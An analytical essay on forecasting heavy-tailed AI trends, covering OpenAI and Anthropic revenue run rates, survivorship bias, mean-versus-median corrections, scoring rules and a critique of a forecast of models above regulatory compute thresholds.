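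Investors also seem to have started from the wrong month. According to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*, the 70% rise was measured from the beginning of July, when a September figure of $50 billion implies a run rate of about $29 billion. With steady growth, the run rate would have passed $40 billion in late August without any grossing up, so applying the 70% rise to an August base is enough to produce the whole error. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) notes that Bloomberg reported in August that OpenAI was on pace for more than $40 billion. This fits the wrong-month explanation at least as well as the accounting one, but the public figures aren't enough to tell which mistake mattered more.

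An outlier rule with a single cutoff strict enough to reject the false $68 billion figure for OpenAI would also have rejected the true $65 billion figure for Anthropic. The OpenAI figure was 36% above Epoch AI's February trend for that company, and the Anthropic figure was nearly 90% above its trend.

Checking a figure against another measure of the same thing works better. OpenAI booked $6.7 billion of revenue in the second quarter, or $27 billion a year. To reach $68 billion a year by the end of September, its revenue would have had to grow about 2.5-fold in four and a half months. That was possible, since Anthropic's revenue had just grown almost as much in a single quarter, but needing such fast growth was a good reason to ask how investors had arrived at the $68 billion figure.

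### Run rate and booked revenue

Booked revenue is what a firm records over a period. In a growing firm it always trails the run rate, which OpenAI calculates by adding the value of active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage. If revenue grows steadily by a factor G over a year, then:

booked revenue for the year = year-end run rate × (1 − 1/G) ÷ ln G

At 3× growth, booked revenue is 61% of the closing run rate, and at 9× it is 40%. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, so the formula predicts $3.6 billion of booked revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports roughly $4.6 billion. The formula's estimate is too low because much of the growth came early in the year.

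Comparing booked revenue with a run rate distorts growth. Going from $4.6 billion booked in 2025 to a run rate of $65 billion in July looks like a 14-fold rise, about twice the true increase in the run rate. Press reports also label figures inconsistently. PYMNTS describes $74 billion as investors' reduced year-end forecast for Anthropic, while Business Standard reports it as SemiAnalysis's estimate of the revenue Anthropic had already reached.

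Run rates are useful for fitting trends because they are recent and frequent. Booked revenue is reported later, but it is backed by audited accounts once a firm is public, and the firm can't choose a flattering month to report. A sensible compromise is to fit the trend to booked quarters where they exist and use the run rate only to extend it to the present.

### Base rates for continued growth

Extrapolating a firm's revenue means treating its own past as the best guide to its future. The alternative is to use a base rate, which is how often similar firms have achieved the same growth. You and Bye write that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, and that mature technology giants have lately grown by 20–30%. They also quote Exponential View's observation that growth at traditional software companies spikes and then levels off one or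 two years after a company finds a market for its product.

The first of these facts is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that few firms ever reach such growth, but a forecaster needs to know how often firms already growing that fast keep it up for another year. There are hardly any precedents at revenues of tens of billions of dollars. The software pattern does describe whether fast growth continues, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already broken it before 2026. Their combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then grew 3.5× in under eight months.

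Weighting the base rate heavily would have produced a bad forecast for early 2026. The geometric mean of 2025's combined growth (about 4.6×) and a mature firm's 1.25× is 2.4× a year, which implies a combined run rate of $50 billion by the end of July, less than half the actual figure. The same weighting would have worked much better in the autumn, when OpenAI's revenue stopped growing.

You and Bye suggest that the two can be reconciled if growth comes in bursts. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, and growth then slowed to 3×. Coding agents may have set off a second burst at the end of 2025. If this pattern holds, the trend within a burst doesn't reliably predict growth after it, and the long-run rate depends on how many more capabilities of this kind developers reach. You and Bye noted in August that the two firms' combined revenue nearly doubled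 in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again. The third-quarter figures strengthen the case that this burst is fading, so a forecast for 2027 should start well below 2026's pace. It is also reasonable to keep a substantial chance of another burst, since growth has now picked up twice.

### The firms missing from the data

OpenAI and Anthropic are in these comparisons because they succeeded. Epoch AI's trends begin when each firm reached $1 billion, which most AI start-ups never do, and the sales-forecast study covers only firms large enough for a major stock index. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues note that the rebound they found after very poor years holds only for firms that survive.

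To see how this can mislead, suppose that each year 1,000 firms each have a 10% chance of quadrupling their revenue, and otherwise their revenue stays the same. After three years, on average one firm will have quadrupled its revenue every year. That firm has grown steadily at 4× a year, but its expected growth next year is 1.3×, the same as every other firm's.

The conclusion changes if some firms have a lasting advantage. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 always quadruple every year. After three years, about eleven firms will have quadrupled every year, including those ten, and the expected growth of a firm in that group is about 3.8× the next year. Whether to extrapolate a record like Anthropic's therefore depends on how common lasting advantages are, which a forecaster can't learn from the successful firms' histories alone. A forecaster would need the growth of all the AI firms that started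 at the same time, including those that stalled or closed.

Selection can also affect which dates appear in a series. Private firms have a reason to announce a run rate when it passes a milestone and to keep quiet when it stalls. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn became public because people familiar with its finances talked to a newspaper. A database built from announcements and leaks probably has too few observations from slow months, and a line fitted to it may not show a slowdown until well after it has begun.

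## Turning a fitted trend into a forecast and choosing what to report

To turn a line fitted to log-transformed data into a forecast, the forecaster has to convert it back into raw units (dollars, FLOP or numbers of models), allow for error in the growth rate, and choose one summary of a wide range of possible outcomes. On heavy-tailed data, each step can change the answer several-fold.

### From logarithms back to raw units

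Exponentiating a median line fitted on the log scale gives a median forecast, because exponentiation preserves order. A least-squares line estimates the mean of the logs, which can differ from their median when the errors are asymmetric. For a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.1 and a minimum of 1, exponentiating the mean log gives 2.48, but the median is 1.88 and the mean is 11.

A forecast of a total needs the mean. If the errors around a least-squares line are normal, the correction is to multiply by e^(σ²/2), where σ is their standard deviation. Naihua Duan's smearing estimator, from 1983, does without the normal assumption:

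mean = e^(fitted log) × average of e^(residual)

For example, if the residuals on the natural-log scale are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, their exponentials average 1.27, so the forecast mean is 27% above the fitted curve.

The e^(σ²/2) correction fails when the errors aren't normal. In the Pareto example it raises 2.48 to only 3.75, about a third of the true mean. It is also very sensitive to σ. If 30 observations around a trend give an estimate of 2 for σ, its 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 2.7, so the correction could be anything from 3.5 to nearly 40.

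Smearing fails when the sample is too small to represent the tail. In a sample of 30, one user who spends 55 times the fitted amount adds 1.8 to the correction factor, but most samples of that size contain no such user. Smearing also gives a finite number when the true mean is infinite. An analyst who drops genuine outliers to fit the slope should include the outliers' residuals in the average, or the total will be too low.

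Neither correction works well when the spread changes. Suppose σ was 1.5 in the first half of the data and 2 in the second. Smearing over all the residuals gives a factor of about 5.2 in a large sample, but the correct factor for a forecast year with σ = 2 is 7.4.

### How an uncertain growth rate compounds

Uncertainty about the growth rate creates a second gap between median and mean, across possible futures. Suppose the median estimate of growth is 4× a year and the uncertainty about its natural logarithm is normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, so that annual growth is between 2.4× and 6.6× with 90% probability. If the same unknown rate applies every year, the standard deviation of the forecast's natural logarithm after T years is 0.3 × T, and the mean forecast exceeds the median by a factor of e^((0.3 × T)²/2).

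| Years ahead | Median growth | Mean growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4× | 4.2× | 2.4× to 6.6× |
| 3 | 64× | 96× | 15× to 280× |
| 5 | 1,024× | 3,150× | 87× to 12,000× |
| 10 | 1.0 million× | 94 million× | 7,500× to 146 million× |

After five years, the outcome falls below the mean 77% of the time. About 44% of the mean comes from the 5% of futures in which growth exceeds 6.6× a year. If chip supply limited total growth to 12,000-fold, the mean would fall to about 2,360-fold and the median would not change.

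This calculation assumes that the error persists from year to year. If growth instead varied independently each year with the same standard deviation, good and bad years would partly cancel, and the five-year mean would be only about 1,280, with a 90% interval of 340 to 3,100. AI trends probably involve both kinds of error, but the persistent kind matters more at long horizons because an analyst who has misjudged the trend makes the same mistake every year.

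A standard deviation of 0.3 is larger than the 0.12 implied by Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for frontier language models. The larger value allows for future changes in the trend, which that interval leaves out, and for the choice of outlier rule, which alone has moved compute growth estimates by more than 0.12.

### Uncertainty about the trend and spread across users

This uncertainty is different from the spread across models, users or firms at one date. If 1,000 users have log-normal monthly spending with a median of $100 and σ = 1.5, their expected total is about $308,000 a month. If everyone's spending grows by the same uncertain factor, next year's monthly total has a median of $1.2 million and a 90% interval of roughly $750,000 to $2 million. For one user picked at random, the median is $400 and the 90% interval is $32 to $5,000.

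A budget for all 1,000 users needs the narrower interval, because high and low spenders largely offset each other in a total, though an error in the growth rate affects every user alike and doesn't cancel. The spread across users and the uncertainty in the growth rate also need separate corrections. Multiplying by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the spread across users, converts the median user's spending to the mean. A second multiplication, to allow for the uncertain growth rate, converts the median forecast of the total to a mean forecast. A forecaster who applies only one of these corrections should say which one.

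### What each measure of error rewards

Whether the median or the mean is the better single forecast depends on how errors are scored. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) showed that a poorly chosen measure can rank ignorant forecasters above an informed one. In its simulation of a volatile asset, a statistician who knew the process predicted the true mean each day, which was 1 on average. A pessimist always predicted 0.05 and an optimist always predicted 5. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. The optimist ranked first when each error was divided by the forecast, and the statistician ranked first only under squared error.

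The statistician lost on absolute error because the median minimizes it, not the mean. Forecasting the median would have cut the error to 0.86. Gneiting also derives the best forecast for the other measures. Applied to the five-year example, these results give very different numbers from a single set of beliefs:

| Measure of error | Best single forecast | Five-year growth |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error ÷ outcome (percentage error) | Median × e^(−σ²) | 108× |
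| Absolute error | Median | 1,024× |
| Squared error of the logs | Geometric mean | 1,024× |
| Squared error | Mean | 3,150× |
| Quantile loss at 0.9 | 90th percentile | 7,000× |
| Absolute error ÷ forecast | Median × e^(σ²) | 9,700× |

In this table σ, the standard deviation of the logged outcome, is 1.5. Percentage error needs particular care because businesses use it widely. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, it was the most common measure, used by 44% to 52% of respondents. Judging AI revenue forecasts by percentage error rewards forecasters for aiming low, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100% of the outcome, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage.

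Quantile loss suits a buyer for whom shortage and surplus have different costs. If a missing unit of computing capacity costs three times as much as an idle one, the best amount to buy is the 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75 quantile of demand. In the example, that means planning for about 2,800-fold growth.

Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either the scoring method or the statistic they should report. For some statistics, no measure of error rewards an honest forecast. One such statistic is conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome beyond a chosen quantile, such as average spending among the heaviest 5% of users. Someone who wants to test forecasts of heavy use should therefore ask for the 95th percentile instead.

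### Scoring a whole distribution

A forecaster can avoid choosing a single number by giving a full distribution, and two scores are common for judging one. The log score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome y. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares the forecast's cumulative probability F(x) with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

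CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Lower is better for both scores, and a forecaster's best strategy under either is to report what they believe. The CRPS equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. It is twice the average of the quantile losses over all quantiles, so it rewards getting the entire range right.

Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 1,024-fold growth over five years. One uses a standard deviation of 1.5 on the natural-log scale and the other uses 0.5. The scores below are also on that scale.

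| Outcome | Log score, wide | Log score, narrow | CRPS, wide | CRPS, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024-fold | 1.32 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 100-fold | 2.53 | 11.05 | 1.56 | 2.04 |

If growth turns out to be 100-fold, or 2.5× a year, the narrow forecast does worse on both scores. Its CRPS penalty is about a third larger than the wide forecast's. Its log score is worse by 8.5, because the wide forecast assigned the outcome about 5,000 times as much density. The log score is therefore a severe test of the tails, but one surprising outcome can determine which forecaster scores better over a dozen forecasts each.

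The choice between dollars and logs also matters for the CRPS. In dollars, a 10% miss on a firm with $65 billion of revenue counts for more than a twofold miss on one with $2 billion, whereas on a log scale an error of a given factor counts equally for both. The choice can't alter how the log score ranks forecasters, because taking logs changes every forecaster's log score by the same amount.

### Combining several forecasters

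Averaging forecasts usually helps. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that the best entries in the M4 forecasting competition combined several methods, and that combinations work best when the methods' errors are not highly correlated. Forecasters of AI trends often start from the same few databases, so including more of their forecasts in an average may add little new information.

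The kind of average matters more when forecasts are skewed. Suppose five people forecast growth of 100×, 500×, 1,000×, 3,000× and 100,000×. The mean is about 20,900×, nearly all of it from one person's forecast, while the geometric mean is about 1,700× and the median is 1,000×. If each number is the mean of that person's own distribution, and all five deserve equal weight, then 20,900× is the mean of the group's combined beliefs. But people usually report something closer to a median, and then the geometric mean or the median is the better summary. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) compared its scenarios with the average of 13 staff members' forecasts of investment in the largest training run of 2028. With a quantity like investment, one or two high answers could largely determine an arithmetic average.

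Probabilities have the same problem. If three forecasters put the chance of an event at 1%, 10% and 50%, the mean is 20%, the median is 10%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 9%.

Combining intervals is harder, because averaging can hide disagreement between forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a median of 100× and another 10,000×, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 on natural logs. Averaging their logged quantiles gives a 90% interval of about 440× to 2,300×, which contains neither median. Averaging their probabilities instead gives 53× to 19,000×, which better reflects the uncertainty when nobody knows which forecaster is right.

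### A forecast of large models to 2028

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning published an unusually well-documented forecast of how many models would exceed the compute thresholds that governments use in regulation, such as the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (90% interval 45 to 148).

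The method starts from total AI computing, growing about 4.1× a year. Kumar and Manning assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. They assume that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, and they divide the compute among sizes with a rule fitted to 2017–2023:

share of compute in models up to size m = (m ÷ largest size)^k

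The simulation draws k at random between 0.9 and 1.1, then draws models from each size band until the band's compute runs out. It repeats the whole process 1,000 times.

The assumed distribution largely determines the answer. When k = 1, the rule implies a simple formula for the number of new models above a threshold in a year:

number = ln(largest size ÷ threshold) ÷ largest model's share of compute

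With the assumed share at its middle value of about 16%, the formula gives ln 10 ÷ 0.158, or about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning's simulations give a median of 14 to 16 for every year from 2025 to 2028. The median is stable because the simulations hold the share and k constant, so it is not separate evidence that the frontier will stay equally crowded.

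The formula also explains why the growth rate has a modest effect. Doubling all training compute adds only ln 2 ÷ 0.158, or about four models a year. Lowering k matters much more for thresholds far below the frontier, because it moves compute from a few huge models to many small ones. At a thousandth of the largest model's size, k = 1 gives 44 models a year and k = 0.6 gives about 140. Kumar and Manning's own alternative runs show the same pattern:

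| Assumption changed | Median above 10^25 FLOP, end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None (main forecast) | 165 | 103–306 |
| Every share from 5% to 50% equally likely for the largest model | 137 | 88–287 |
| Equal weight on the two growth estimates | 195 | 115–363 |
| 70–90% of compute used for training | 221 | 132–380 |
| k between 0.5 and 0.7 | 359 | 205–637 |

The last median lies outside the main forecast's 90% interval. Kumar and Manning tried the lower k as a possible correction for small models missing from Epoch AI's database. Some correction is needed, because Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, and only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. By 2028, 10^25 FLOP will probably be about as far below the frontier as 10^23 FLOP was in 2025, so the actual number of models above 10^25 FLOP could be several times 165. Kumar and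 Manning say that their median is biased low and that the interval does not account for this bias.

The interval is also narrow because the forecast blends two growth estimates, 3.4× and 6.3× a year, giving the lower one three times the weight, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. About 90% of the resulting rates fall between 3.3× and 4.9×, so the simulations almost never reach 6.3×. Letting some simulations follow each estimate would widen the interval. Over four years, the blended rate gives growth of about 280-fold, whereas averaging the four-year growth under each estimate, with the same weights, gives about 490-fold.

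Kumar and Manning checked their method on 2020–2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed count. But they had also used those years to fit the method, so this is weak evidence of how well it forecasts. Epoch AI ran a stricter test on its rival projection by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models across four thresholds, and by 8.5 when the fitting data ended in 2019.

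The two projections are close for the end of 2026, at 24 and about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, but a year later they are 47 and about 80. Epoch AI starts from the number of notable models, which it expects to grow 18% a year, rather than from total compute. It also found that using a different year's compute distribution could change the counts by up to a factor of two. Its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models above 10^26 FLOP.

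### Comparing the forecast with counts so far

Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 45 models above 10^25 FLOP, with an interval of 32 to 64. By the middle of that year, Epoch AI had identified 33 and could not rule out 22 more. The forecast was therefore on track, but this was an easy test to pass because the mid-year count could have been anywhere from 33 to 55.

The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP looks lower than forecast. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was seven, with an interval of 3 to 11. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and its estimated compute range for Opus 4 started at half the threshold. Grok 4 followed in July. Later releases could have raised the total, but few developers publish enough about their training compute to tell.

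The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 models above 10^26 FLOP, with an interval of 12 to 38. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP makes the lower half of that interval more likely. According to backslashN, Anthropic's figure includes post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, as does Kumar and Manning's training budget. However, OpenAI and Google could still have trained many models above 10^26 FLOP without disclosing it.

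Errors in individual compute estimates, which can be up to thirtyfold in Epoch AI's database, also inflate the count of models above a threshold near the frontier. Many more models lie just below 10^26 FLOP than above it, so random errors add more models to the count than they remove.

IT之家 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, that would have increased the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 24 to 77.

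### Matching the statistic to the question

| Question | Statistic | How to forecast it | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will a typical user spend? | Median | Median line on logs, converted directly | Absolute error |
| What will total demand be? | Sum, or number of users × mean | Extend the known total, or correct the median to a mean | Squared error, or quantile loss if shortage and surplus costs differ |
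| How large will the largest model be? | Maximum or a high quantile | Trend in the top few models, with a fixed selection rule | Quantile loss |
| Will a model exceed a threshold by a given date? | Probability | Share of the forecast distribution above the threshold | Log score |

Taleb points out that the chance of crossing a threshold and the expected excess over it often move in opposite directions when uncertainty rises. In the five-year example, the chance of growth above 3,150-fold is 23%. If the standard deviation of log growth rises from 1.5 to 2 while mean growth stays the same, that chance drops to 16%, but the expected excess over 3,150-fold, counting outcomes below it as zero, rises from about 1,720 to 2,150. The same increase in uncertainty would therefore lead a regulator counting the models above a threshold to prepare for less, but a power company paid to meet all demand to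 prepare for more.

### A reporting standard

A forecast based on heavy-tailed data should come with eight items:

| Item | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Sample size, including the number of separate firms or laboratories | Judge whether the sample could contain the tail |
| Median | Forecast the typical unit |
| Upper quantiles, ideally the 90th and 99th percentiles | Estimate the spread and see whether it is changing |
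| Mean or total, with the method used to obtain it | Plan budgets and capacity |
| Share held by the largest unit or the top 1% | See how far the total depends on a few observations |
| Exclusion rule and the reason for it | Apply the same rule to new data |
| Results with and without the exclusions | See whether the conclusion depends on them |
| Predictive interval, with a note of what it omits | Compare the forecast with the eventual outcome |

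The predictive interval must cover the future value itself, so it must include scatter around the trend when the target is a single model or firm. A confidence interval for the slope is much narrower and doesn't show the range of likely future values.

Kumar and Manning meet most of this standard, but their forecast shows why exclusions should be reported separately. They treated 2018 as an outlier because one image-recognition model, ResNet-101, took about 78% of that year's recorded compute. They also extended the range for the largest model's share down to 5%, although the lowest share they cite is about 10%. Both choices raise the forecast. With a share of 78%, the formula gives three models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, not 15. There may be good reasons to expect more models close to the largest than in 2018, but readers would need a forecast that includes that year to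 see how much the exclusion matters.

### Readers who need one number

A finance director with one budget line to fill may reasonably find eight items too many. Gneiting accepts that decisions, reporting rules and tradition often require a single figure. The standard allows this if the forecaster chooses the figure to suit its use and states which statistic it is. "Median growth of about 1,000-fold in five years, with a 90% interval of 87 to 12,000" fits in one sentence, and the other items can go in a table underneath.

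Reporting both a median of 1,024 and a mean of 3,150 lets readers pick whichever supports a decision they have already made. Leaving one out would not solve this, because the forecaster could make the same biased choice without readers knowing. It is better to agree on the headline statistic before fitting the trend. For a capacity budget in which shortages cost three times as much as surpluses, that statistic would be the 0.75 quantile, and the report would give only its value, 2,800.
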